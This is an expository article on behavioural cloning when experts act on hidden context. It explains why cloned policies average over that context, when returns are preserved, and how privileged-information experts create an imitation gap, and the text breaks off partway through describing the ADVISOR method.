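# Behavioural cloning with hidden context: why the learned policy is an average, and when latent-state models recover the separate behaviours

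## What is behavioural cloning, and what is hidden context?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a skill from records of a person or another system performing it. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, uses recorded situations and the actions that followed to fit a model that predicts the action from the situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) traces the method to the late 1980s and to ALVINN, an early self-driving system that mapped visual input directly to control commands. Behavioural cloning is still used heavily in robotics and autonomous driving, and also in language modelling. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats supervised fine-tuning, in which a language model trains on finished example texts, as a form of behavioural cloning. The situation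 is the text so far, and the action is the next token.

Behavioural cloning is attractive because nobody has to define good performance. Showing a robot how to grasp a cup is much easier than specifying a numerical reward for grasping it well. But the learner receives only the recorded data, and experts often act on information that wasn't recorded.

### States, policies and demonstrations

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in a state $s$, an agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A reward function scores each step, but in imitation learning the learner does not receive the scores.

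A policy is a rule for acting. Written $\pi(a \mid s)$, it gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Running a policy from the start of an episode to the end produces a trajectory,

$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_T, a_T),$$

and a demonstration is a trajectory that the expert produced. The expert may be a person with a joystick, a scripted controller or another trained network. The learner is the policy that trains on the demonstrations.

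The "expert" in behavioural cloning need not be good at the task. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) presents behavioural cloning as assuming that the expert acts optimally, whereas *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) stresses that its expert is an arbitrary policy. The second reading is safer. Optimality matters if the clone is meant to perform the task well, but the fitting procedure doesn't use it and will copy a bad driver's actions just as faithfully.

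### Cloning as supervised learning

The procedure itself is short. As Santana lays it out, one first flattens the demonstrations into a single list of $M$ state-action pairs, then shuffles the list, cuts it into small batches, and repeatedly nudges the policy's parameters $\theta$ in whatever direction reduces a loss on the current batch. When the actions are discrete (left, right, brake), the standard loss is the negative log-likelihood,

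$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j).$$

Each term penalises the policy for giving low probability to the expert's action. The term is about 0.11 if the policy gave that action a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave it 0.1. Minimising the sum therefore finds the policy under which the recorded actions were most probable. Sriraman and colleagues point out that this is also the maximum-likelihood estimate for whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities, and the transition probabilities do not depend on $\theta$, so they do not affect which $\theta$ is optimal.

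For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, the common choice is the squared error between the predicted action $\mu_\theta(s)$ and the recorded one:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \mu_\theta(s_j) \rVert^2.$$

*Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that drive among pedestrians, presents both squared error and negative log-likelihood. If the policy outputs a bell curve of fixed width centred on $\mu_\theta(s)$, the negative log-likelihood is the squared error, up to a scale factor and a constant. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) also lists absolute error, hinge loss and Kullback–Leibler divergence as losses.

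Flattening the episodes into a shuffled list of pairs removes any record of which pairs came from the same episode. Santana acknowledges that treating the pairs as independent ignores the correlations between consecutive actions, and justifies this as a way to simplify the computation. That is reasonable when the state contains everything the expert acted on. Otherwise, the correlations between consecutive actions within an episode may be the only evidence of what is missing.

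Behavioural cloning learns from a fixed set of recordings, while some other imitation methods also let the learner act in the environment during training. DAgger (dataset aggregation) runs the learner's current policy, and the expert labels each state reached with the action it would have taken. GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) rewards the learner for behaviour that a second network misclassifies as the expert's.

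Because a clone learns only from recordings, its small mistakes can carry it into states that no expert visited, where it predicts poorly and makes further mistakes. Foster and colleagues showed that with the log-likelihood loss, the number of demonstrations needed does not have to grow with episode length, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of candidate policies is not too complex. Theorists had long thought that compounding mistakes made the clone's shortfall in reward grow with the square of the episode length.

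Most of their analysis also assumes realizability, which means that the class of policies open to the learner contains the expert's own policy. This is plausible when the learner and the expert see the same state. If the expert's choices depend on a variable that the learner never receives, no function of the learner's inputs equals the expert's policy, however large the network.

### What the record leaves out

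*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes equal access to the state by expert and learner as an unstated assumption in much of the field. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) traces the same assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the expert's reward function first and then a policy, so the problem is not limited to cloning. According to *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026), realistic systems rarely satisfy this assumption. For example, a human demonstrator sees and feels more than a robot's sensors detect.

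A hidden context is anything that influenced the expert's actions but is missing from the learner's observations. In their textbook, Gammelli and colleagues write demonstrations as pairs of a trajectory and the context in which the expert carried it out, such as a task description or the layout of the environment. Removing the context from every pair leaves a dataset with hidden context.

The causal literature uses a related term, "hidden confounder". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) defines it as a variable present in the environment but absent from the demonstrations. This definition is slightly too narrow here, because some of what influences an expert's actions is in the expert's mind.

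Hidden contexts differ in three respects, and the differences cut across one another.

Intent is a hidden context in the expert. Seo and Unhelkar (2024), in *IDIL*, give the example of people clearing blocks off a table, where some start with the red block and others with the green or the blue. A camera shows where the blocks are but not which one the person has in mind. Privileged information is a hidden context in the environment, which the expert observes and the learner does not. In a driving example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), the demonstrator hears other cars' horns, but the dataset contains only images.

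Researchers sometimes deliberately give the expert information that the learner lacks. For training in simulated buildings, the most convenient expert is often a shortest-path program with access to the full map, while the learner will have only its own view once deployed. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) discuss several such experts and prove that a learner that copies one ends up averaging over the information only the expert had.

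Intent and privileged information have the same form in the cloning loss, since in both cases the expert follows some $\pi_E(a \mid s, u)$ and the record lacks $u$. They differ in what counts as a good copy. In the blocks example, where $u$ is intent, either order clears the table, so a learner can settle on one and keep to it. A learner that cannot hear the horn is missing privileged information, and no fixed choice will do because braking is right only when the horn sounds.

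Hidden contexts differ in how long they last. Some hold for a whole episode. For example, a delivery van's load stays the same from the depot to the first stop, and the driver adjusts the braking to it all the way. Swamy and colleagues study this case, in which the environment draws a context at the start of each episode and keeps it until the next reset. Other contexts change during an episode, as when a driver decides halfway home to stop for petrol. Seo and Unhelkar model such changes with a probability for each next intent given the current intent and the state.

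How long the hidden context lasts determines how much evidence about it can accumulate. If the context is fixed, every action the expert takes is evidence about the same unknown. If the context changes constantly and each value is evident for only one step, then, as Swamy and colleagues note, using the history does not help the learner refine its estimate.

A hidden context can affect only the demonstrator's choices, or it can also affect the environment's dynamics or the reward. The intention to take the red block first affects only the person's choices. The van's load changes both how the driver brakes and how the van responds to braking, so it enters the dynamics. Tagor and colleagues list payload, wind and friction as conditions of this kind. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) uses the speed limit as its hidden factor in driving data. The limit doesn't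 change the car's physics, but it changes how people drive, and it changes the reward by determining which speeds count as good driving.

A context that affects the dynamics shows up in the states as well as in the actions. For example, someone could make a fair guess at the van's load just from how quickly it slowed for a given press of the brake pedal. A context that affects only the expert's choices can show up only through those choices.

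Several of these features can occur together. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) give the example of airline ticket pricing, where the people who set the profit margins know about seasonal patterns and outside events that are not recorded in the dataset. This privileged information changes over time, and in their model it can affect the expert's choices, the dynamics and the reward at the same time.

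Their example also includes fluctuations in operating costs, which push the recorded prices up and down. The experts do not know about these fluctuations when they set their margins, and the learner does not observe them either. Shao and colleagues treat them as confounding noise. A learner should filter this noise out, because it changes the recorded actions without reflecting any decision. A hidden context, by contrast, is something the expert had some reason to act on.

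### A corridor with three forks

The example used here is a corridor on a grid, with an entrance at one end, an exit at the other, and three forks in between. Each fork has a left and a right branch that rejoin before the next fork, so everyone who enters the corridor passes all three forks.

The experts come in two types, in equal numbers:

| | Probability of turning left at each fork | Share of experts |
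|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.9 | one half |
| Type B | 0.1 | one half |

An expert keeps its type for the whole episode, and given the type, each turn is independent of earlier turns. Between forks, both types walk on without making any decisions. The recorded state contains only the position.

The expert's type is a hidden context (an intent, or perhaps just a habit) that stays fixed for the episode and affects only the expert's choices. The corridor also separates the problem of hidden context from the problem of drifting into states the demonstrations don't cover. Both types sometimes take either branch, so enough demonstrations will cover every cell of the grid, and a learner that turns the "wrong" way rejoins the common path a few steps later.

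Now suppose an observer sees one expert turn left at the first fork. Before the turn, the probability that the expert was type A was one half, which is called the prior. To revise it with Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability of the observed action under that type, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. The revised probability is called the posterior.

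$$P(A \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.5}{0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.50} = 0.9$$

Counting experts gives the same result. Of 100 experts, 50 are type A and 50 are type B. About 45 of the type A experts and 5 of the type B experts turn left, so type A makes about 45 of the 50 left turns.

The prior matters as much as the turn. If only one expert in ten were type A, the two products, $0.9 \times 0.1$ and $0.1 \times 0.9$, would be equal, so after a left turn the observer would consider the two types equally likely.

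The posterior also depends on what the observer sees. While an expert is on the left branch of the first fork, its position shows which way it turned, and the posterior for type A is 0.9. After the branches rejoin and the expert reaches the second fork, the posterior is still 0.9 for an observer who remembers the first turn, but it returns to one half for an observer who sees only the current position, because all experts of both types pass through that cell.

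## Why does the cloned policy come out as an average, and when does that matter?

A clone trained on the corridor data turns left half the time at every fork, even though each type of expert strongly prefers one side. This happens because one half is the best prediction from position alone, and the log loss measures only how well the clone predicts the experts' turns.

### How the log loss produces the average

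Take a single recorded state $s$ and suppose that the data are unlimited. Let $u$ be the hidden context, and let $p(u \mid s)$ be the share of recorded visits to $s$ that happened in context $u$. Action $a$ then appears in the record at $s$ with frequency

$$q(a \mid s) = \sum_u p(u \mid s)\, \pi_E(a \mid s, u).$$

A learner with policy $\pi$ has an expected log loss at $s$ of

$$-\sum_a q(a \mid s) \ln \pi(a \mid s) = -\sum_a q(a \mid s) \ln q(a \mid s) + \sum_a q(a \mid s) \ln \frac{q(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}.$$

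The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $\pi$ is from $q$ and is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when $\pi$ equals $q$, the average of each context's action probabilities, weighted by how likely that context is given the state. At a fork in the corridor, this average is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$.

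The average in each cell weights the two types by how many recorded visits each made to that cell, not by how many experts belong to each type. If type B experts tended to stand still for a few steps in some cell, the record would contain extra type B rows for that cell, and the average there would be closer to type B's behaviour even though the two types are equally common.

Weihs and colleagues call this result Policy Averaging. In their version, the learner's observation $o$ is a function of the full state, and the best imitation at $o$ is the average of the expert's action probabilities over all the states that produce $o$. Their proof lets the learner choose any policy on its observations, so a larger network cannot help. More data does not help either, because it only brings the observed frequencies closer to $q$. The average is weighted by how often the training procedure visits each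 state, so DAgger, which uses states from the learner's own runs, gives an average with different weights.

At each fork the clone's expected training loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, while a learner that also received the expert's type as an input could get down to about 0.325. The difference, about 0.368, is the mutual information between the action and the hidden context given the state. It measures how much knowing the context would improve the prediction, and more training on positions alone cannot remove it.

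A high loss doesn't prove that a hidden context exists. If a single expert tossed a fair coin at every fork, the clone's loss would also be 0.693, and the shuffled state-action pairs would look the same as those from types A and B. Only the order of turns within an episode distinguishes the two cases.

### Sampling, averaging the actions, or taking the likeliest one

The averaged policy is an average of probabilities, which is different from an average of actions. Suppose half the drivers approaching a tree in a field steer 30 degrees left and half steer 30 degrees right. The averaged policy gives each action a probability of one half, so a clone that samples from it steers round the tree. The mean of the two actions is zero degrees, which would take the car straight into the tree.

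Squared error leads to the mean. Write $\bar a$ for the mean recorded action at $s$. For any prediction $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert a - \bar a \rVert^2 + \lVert \bar a - \mu \rVert^2,$$

and only the last term depends on $\mu$, so the best prediction is $\bar a$. Switching to the log loss is not enough to avoid this if the policy can output only a single bell curve, because the best fit to two equal clusters of steering angles puts its one peak between them. To get the mixture, the learner needs both the log loss (or something like it) and a policy class that can represent several peaks. With discrete actions this comes for free.

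*MARS Policy* (Jia, An and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem with averaging actions in a two-dimensional navigation task with four valid passages and 200 demonstrations. A deterministic policy trained by regression frequently got stuck near an obstacle. It sometimes reached the target by settling on one passage, but Jia and colleagues credit most of these successes to randomness during training. A policy that samples its actions took one of the four passages in 97 of 100 runs, using each nearly equally often.

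Outside tasks designed to show it, this happens less often than the textbook account suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared regression policies with generative ones, which sample from a learned distribution of actions, on 28 common robot-learning benchmarks, using the same network architectures for both. The generative policies led by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mainly ones that require high precision.

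Pan and colleagues also took a trained generative policy and replaced each sampled action with the mean of 64 samples. Success fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.95 on a block-pushing task, from 0.99 to 0.97 in a simulated kitchen, and from 0.80 to 0.76 on a tool-hanging task. If the policy had learned separate behaviour modes, averaging should have made it fail.

They attribute this to robot observations having many dimensions and demonstrations being few, so the data rarely contain two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. A regression network can then fit both behaviours by switching sharply from one to the other as the observation changes slightly. This helps the clone finish the task, but incidental details of the scene, rather than the expert's reasons, determine which behaviour it shows.

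The same work contains some evidence that conflicts matter a little. When Pan and colleagues collected new demonstrations from a policy with its randomness switched off, the generative policies' lead over regression shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. They treat this as a slight narrowing, though the gap fell by more than half. When they constructed data in which the expert had two behaviours at the same state, regression averaged them, as the formula predicts. A small gridworld is closer to this constructed case, because the experts repeatedly pass through the same few cells.

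A third kind of clone fits the averaged policy and then always takes its likeliest action. This works well at the tree, because the clone picks one side and keeps to it. In the corridor with equal numbers of each type, chance differences in the training data determine which way the clone turns. If 60% of the experts were type A, the averaged policy would turn left with probability 0.58, but the likeliest-action clone would turn left every time. Its behaviour would be more extreme than either type's and would not reflect type B's at all.

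### What the average loses in the corridor

For a clone that samples, each turn in the corridor is a fresh coin toss. All three turns agree in $2 \times 0.5^3 = 25\%$ of its runs. For the experts the figure is $0.9^3 + 0.1^3 = 73\%$, whichever type they belong to. The full distribution of left turns looks like this:

| Left turns in a run | Experts | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 13.5% | 37.5% |
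| 2 | 13.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 36.5% | 12.5% |

Most experts turn either left at every fork or right at every fork, while the clone usually mixes left and right turns. Yet at each fork, the clone turns left half the time, the same proportion as the experts as a group.

The clone mixes the types' behaviours because the branches rejoin, so it in effect draws a type again at each fork. This doesn't happen in the tree example, where a driver who has begun to steer left is soon in a position that only left-steering drivers reach, so $p(u \mid s)$ shifts to that type and the clone keeps steering left.

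### Why the expected return can survive

Whether the loss of consistency matters depends on what the clone is for. If the aim is a good score that depends only on the recorded states and actions, the averaged policy does exactly as well as the pool of experts it was cloned from.

The argument runs through occupancy, the expected number of times that a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With a discount factor $\gamma < 1$, which makes later steps count for less, the occupancy of a policy $\pi$ is

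$$x_\pi(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\right].$$

If the reward $R(s,a)$ depends only on state and action, the expected return is $\sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, x_\pi(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy $x_\pi$ therefore have the same expected return, even if their individual runs look very different.

In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) proved that any pool of policies from which an agent draws one at random at the start of each episode is equivalent to a single policy. They wanted to replace random mixtures with something simpler, but the result also applies to a pool of experts with a fixed hidden context, which has the same form. The proof has four steps.

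1. Let $\alpha(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s \mid s', a')$ the probability of moving from $s'$ to $s$ after action $a'$. Every policy's occupancy obeys a conservation law, because each visit to $s$ is either a start or an arrival from somewhere else:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \gamma \sum_{s', a'} x(s', a')\, P(s \mid s', a').$$

2. Let context $u$ have probability $\lambda_u$ and its policy have occupancy $x_u$. The pool's occupancy is $\bar x = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$. The conservation law is linear and every $x_u$ obeys it, so $\bar x$ obeys it too.

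3. Define $\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \bar x(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \bar x(s,a')$. Multiplying the conservation law for $\bar x$ by $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ gives

$$\bar x(s,a) = \hat\pi(a \mid s)\Big[\alpha(s) + \gamma \sum_{s', a'} \bar x(s', a')\, P(s \mid s', a')\Big].$$

The occupancy of $\hat\pi$ also satisfies this equation, which has only one solution. For any two solutions, the absolute values of the entries in their difference add up to at most $\gamma$ times that sum, so the difference must be zero. So $\hat\pi$ has occupancy $\bar x$ and earns the same return as the pool.

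4. It remains to see that $\hat\pi$ is the averaged policy. Since $x_u(s,a)$ equals the visits to $s$ in context $u$ times $\pi_E(a \mid s,u)$, dividing by the total visits to $s$ gives $\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_u p(u \mid s)\, \pi_E(a \mid s, u)$, with weights that count visits, as in cloning.

In the corridor, suppose each left turn earns one point. Type A experts earn 2.7 points on average and type B experts earn 0.3, so the pool averages 1.5. The clone turns left with probability one half at each of the three forks, so it also averages 1.5. Suppose instead that a run earns one point if all three turns go the same way. The experts then average 0.73 and the clone averages 0.25. The theorem does not apply to this second reward because it depends on past turns, which the recorded state leaves out.

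If the state included the earlier turns, the theorem would apply again, but cloning would produce a different policy. That policy would turn left with probability 0.82 after one left turn and 0.89 after two left turns, and all its turns would go the same way in 73% of runs.

### The assumptions, and a clock that is missing

Syed and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below one, and rewards and dynamics that depend only on state and action. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, relax several of these conditions. Their theorem covers infinite state spaces and experts whose behaviour depends on anything earlier in the episode, such as a driver who changes plans halfway home. It also covers undiscounted returns, provided that the states can be split into countably many sets, each with a finite expected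 number of visits.

The usual cloning loss counts every recorded step equally, which gives the right weights for an undiscounted return. Laroche and colleagues also noticed that if the return is discounted, a step at time $t$ has to count $\gamma^t$ in the loss. Otherwise the clone's weights are slightly off whenever the experts' behaviour depends on more than the current state.

They illustrate the theorem with an environment small enough to check by hand. It has one state and two actions, "loop" and "stop". An expert might loop nine times and then stop, with the step count as its hidden context. Without discounting, the averaged policy stops with probability one tenth at each step. The expert and the clone both average nine loops and one stop per run, so their occupancies match. But the expert's runs all last ten steps, while the clone's vary from one step to dozens.

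If the episode is limited to ten steps and stopping in time earns one point, the expert always gets the point, but the clone gets it in only $1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$ of its runs. The conservation law no longer holds, because whether an episode continues now depends on the step number, which the state doesn't contain. Adding the step number to the recorded state fixes this, and in this example it makes the clone an exact copy. Many benchmarks have a fixed horizon and leave the step number out of the observation, so it is easy to miss that the law doesn't hold.

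### What breaks the guarantee

The most serious failures occur when the hidden context affects the reward. Suppose type A experts have errands on the left branches and type B experts on the right, and a run earns a point for each turn towards its own errand. Experts of both types now earn 2.7 points on average, while a clone working for either type earns 1.5. The horn in the driving example is a hidden context of this kind. Weihs and colleagues observed such failures in gridworld tests with an expert that had more information than the learner.

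A context that changes the dynamics causes a similar problem. Step 2 of the proof fails because each context has its own transition probabilities, so the sum of the occupancies need not satisfy the conservation law for any one environment. For the delivery van, an average of light and heavy braking may suit neither load.

The guarantee also requires the clone to sample from the averaged policy. A clone that outputs mean actions can reach places where no expert went, such as the inside of the tree. A clone that always takes the most likely action also loses the guarantee, and it can score higher or lower than the pool. With 60% type A experts and one point per left turn, the pool earns 1.74, while this clone always turns left and earns 3. If the points were for right turns, the pool would earn 1.26 and the same clone would earn nothing.

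The theorem describes the limit of unlimited data. With finite data, the cloned policy also has estimation error, which shrinks more slowly when experts disagree. If all experts take the same action in some state, one visit is enough to learn it. If half of them always go left and half always go right, the learner's estimate of the proportion is typically still off by about 5 percentage points after 100 visits.

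Sriraman and colleagues found a related problem when experts are merely noisy. They used a set of school mathematics problems to compare offline cloning with their own method, which trains on the learner's outputs using feedback from the expert. The two were competitive when the expert had little noise, but the offline clone did much worse when the expert was very noisy, even though the clone's policy class contained the expert's policy.

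Finally, someone may need the separate behaviours themselves, for example to predict what a particular person will do next or to populate a simulation with realistic drivers. An averaged policy is then inadequate even if it achieves equal return. Seo and Unhelkar point out that quite different models of intent can share the same state-action occupancy. In the corridor, the pool of two types has the same occupancy as one expert who tosses a coin. So methods like GAIL, which try to match the experts' state-action distribution instead of predicting their actions, cannot separate the types by matching it more closely, because the averaged policy already matches it perfectly. Seo and Unhelkar instead include the intent in the occupancy, which requires inferring the intent first.

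### Experts trained to have a bad average

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, used the averaging result as a defence against cloning. They imagined a company whose robots work in public, where a competitor can record them and train a clone. They asked whether the company could deploy several policies that each do the job but whose average does not.

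Zhan and colleagues tried this on a 10-by-10 grid with the goal in one corner. The agent starts on a random square and loses one point per step until it reaches the goal, up to 100 points. One of two experts, drawn at random, handles each episode. The training objective is the experts' return minus a multiple of the averaged policy's return. They can compute the averaged policy's return without training a clone because that policy follows the formula above. They then trained a clone on a million recorded steps. For comparison, they also cloned ordinary pairs of policies of similar skill and pairs that had barely trained.

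| Pool of experts | Experts' return | Clone's return |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against cloning | −16.24 | −44.27 |
| Ordinary, similar skill | −16.74 | −16.67 |
| Ordinary, barely trained | −44.59 | −44.52 |

Cloning the ordinary pools lost no performance, as expected from the occupancy theorem. The experts in the adversarial pool did somewhat worse than an optimal policy, which averages −9, but their clone did far worse still. The experts achieved this by taking detours and standing still on certain squares. Two squares next to the goal were among the worst places to start.

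The time limit probably explains why this result appears to contradict the theorem, even though the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are the same for both experts, and the clone had plenty of data. Zhan and colleagues calculated how long each policy takes to reach the goal from each square and capped the answer at 100 steps, but the state doesn't include the time elapsed. When an expert stands still on a square more or less forever, the pool loses only 100 points, and only in the episodes that reach that square. Without the cap, the expert's expected visits to that square would be enormous or infinite, and the pool's true return would be terrible as well. So the experiment doesn't show that averaging is dangerous in general. The two untouched comparison pools suggest that a bad average of this kind takes deliberate effort to produce, at least when reward and dynamics don't depend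 on the context.

The defence also assumes that the clone uses only the current state. In preliminary tests, Zhan and colleagues used a clone that inferred from the trajectory so far which expert it was imitating, and found only a minor difference between its performance and the pool's.

### When averaging beats the experts

So far the differences between experts have been worth keeping. But sometimes they are just mistakes, and then averaging the experts can produce a policy better than any single expert's.

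Suppose a position in a game offers ten moves, and each player picks the best one 40% of the time and otherwise picks uniformly at random among the other nine. The averaged policy plays the best move with probability 0.4 and each bad move with probability about 0.07. A clone that samples from this policy is as weak as the players, but a clone that always takes the most likely move plays the best one every time. Taking the most likely move is in effect a vote among the players, and the best move wins with only 40% of the votes because the errors are spread across the other nine.

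Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language-model-style networks on the move lists of human games from Lichess, keeping only games by players rated below a cutoff of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The hidden context is who is playing, including that player's habits and blind spots. The researchers then varied the sampling temperature. At temperature 1 the network samples from the learned distribution, and near 0 it almost always plays the most likely move.

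Close to temperature 0, the networks trained on players below 1000 and below 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The improvement came from relatively few positions. For the network trained on players below 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This is what one would expect if the vote mainly removes blunders.

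Lowering the temperature was essential. Zhang and colleagues proved that the plain average never scores higher than the best expert in their setting, where every expert is equally likely to have labelled any given input. This is because its score is the mean of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them.

The network trained on players below 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because its data were less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but random errors do not explain the difference between a 1500 player and a 2000 player. They found that moves in the higher-rated datasets varied less. However, they could measure this only in positions that recur often, which are mostly openings, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

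Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, later tested the idea with errors they could control. They generated connected facts about fictional people and places, and simulated experts who each knew part of them and held false beliefs about the rest. Then they fine-tuned a small language model, GPT-2, on the experts' writings. With 100 experts who each had 20% of the facts right, and whose errors were independent, the model answered over 80% of queries correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

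This result depends entirely on the errors being independent. If 45% of the players in the ten-move example fell for the same trap and 40% found the best move, the clone would make that mistake every time. A vote also makes no sense when the experts disagree for good reasons. In the corridor, neither type is making a mistake, and always choosing the most likely action discards the smaller group's behaviour.

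Abreu and colleagues also describe how the plain average can beat every expert without changing the temperature. Zhang and colleagues had assumed equal weights, but in real data the weights $p(u \mid s)$ vary with the input, because people tend to write about what they know. For two experts, Abreu and colleagues prove that the average can beat both only if, across the test inputs, the expert more likely to have produced the data also tends to be the better one.

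For example, suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's. On a test drawn equally from both fields, each scores 60%. If the specialist wrote 90% of the text in each field and the other expert wrote the rest, the averaged policy scores $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 84\%$. This is consistent with the occupancy theorem, because the two experts were also right 84% of the time in the text they wrote. The averaged policy scores higher than either expert only because the test makes each of them answer questions they would normally have left to the other.

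## What happens when the expert sees facts that the learner cannot?

The averaged policy earns the same return as the experts only if the reward and the dynamics are the same in every hidden context. This is usually not the case when the expert has privileged information, because that information often determines which action is right. The learner that cannot hear the horn, for example, brakes some fraction of the time whether or not the horn sounds.

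Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the difference between the expert's policy and the best copy that the learner's observations allow. How much reward the learner loses because of this gap depends on the task. They give two small examples, one in which the learner wastes time and one in which it would do better not to imitate at all.

### A goal at one end of a line

The one-dimensional Lighthouse gridworld is a row of cells numbered from $-N$ to $N$. The goal is at $-N$ or $N$ with equal probability. The agent starts at 0 and moves one cell left or right per step. The expert sees the goal and walks straight to it in $N$ steps. The learner sees only the cells within $i$ steps of its position, but it remembers everything it has seen and done.

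The best policy for such a learner is to pick a direction, say right, and walk $N-i$ steps until the right-hand end comes into view. Half the time the goal is there, and the whole trip takes $N$ steps. Otherwise the learner walks the $N-i$ steps back to the start and then $N$ more to the other end. The expected length is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}N + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[2(N-i) + N\big] = 2N - i.$$

The averaged policy does much worse. Until an end comes into view, the expert is equally likely to be going left or right, so the learner tosses a coin at every step. Write $m = N-i$ for the distance at which an end becomes visible, and $T(x)$ for the expected number of steps from cell $x$ until that happens. Then

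$$T(x) = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}T(x-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}T(x+1), \qquad T(m) = T(-m) = 0,$$

and the solution is $T(x) = m^2 - x^2$. From the start this gives $(N-i)^2$ steps. The goal is then either $i$ steps ahead or $2N-i$ steps behind, with equal probability, which adds $N$ steps on average. The total is $(N-i)^2 + N$.

| $N$ | Sight radius $i$ | Expert | Best learner | Averaged policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
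| 4 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 19 | 91 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 39 | 381 |

With $N=4$ and $i=1$, the imitator takes nine more steps than the expert. Three of those are unavoidable because the imitator can't see the goal, and the other six come from imitating an expert who can. In general, the avoidable part is $(N-i)(N-i-1)$ steps, which grows roughly with the square of the distance the imitator has to cover without seeing the goal.

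This calculation relies on Weihs and colleagues' assumption that the agent's path so far is independent of where the goal is. That would be true if the agent wandered at random while the expert labelled each step. It is not true of recordings of the expert's own walks, because the expert visits cells to the right of the start only when the goal is on the right. A clone trained on those recordings chooses left or right at random at the start and then keeps going that way. In half its runs it reaches an end with no goal, and the recordings contain no example of what to do there.

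*PAST* (2026), a paper on language models that learn from better-informed copies of themselves, gives an extreme example of training states that reveal nothing about the expert's private information. The task is to write $T$ identical binary digits. The learner writes random digits and succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or 1 in 512 for ten digits. The expert privately receives one random digit and repeats it, so it always succeeds. But when the expert labels the learner's own strings, its private digit is independent of everything the learner has written so far. The learner's best prediction at every position is therefore still fifty-fifty, and training changes nothing. If the learner had trained on the expert's strings instead, it could have learned to repeat its own first digit and so always succeed.

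### Doors that only the expert can tell apart

In the Lighthouse example the imitator is slow but eventually reaches the goal. In the second example, Poisoned Doors, it can end up with a negative reward. An agent faces $N \geq 3$ doors. The first has a combination lock whose code is the same in every episode, and opening it gives a reward of 1. The others are unlocked. One of them, chosen afresh each episode, gives a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives $-2$.

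The expert knows which door pays 2 and opens it. The imitator sees a demonstrator who opens each of the unlocked doors equally often, so it picks one of those $N-1$ doors at random. Its expected return is

$$\frac{2 - 2(N-2)}{N-1} = -\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1},$$

which is about $-0.67$ for four doors and approaches $-2$ as the number of doors grows. The best policy for an agent without the expert's knowledge is to enter the code and collect 1 every time. The expert never does this, because it always has something better to do.

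Reinforcement learning, which learns from reward by trial and error, has a different problem here because it has to find the code. In the version that Weihs and colleagues tested, the code has ten digits with three possible values each, so there are 59,049 possible codes, and a wrong one earns no reward. Starting with imitation makes this harder, because the learner first has to unlearn its habit of opening unlocked doors.

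### Imitating only where it is possible

Weihs and colleagues proposed a method called ADVISOR, which uses imitation in states where the learner can reproduce the expert's choice and reward elsewhere. Its loss is

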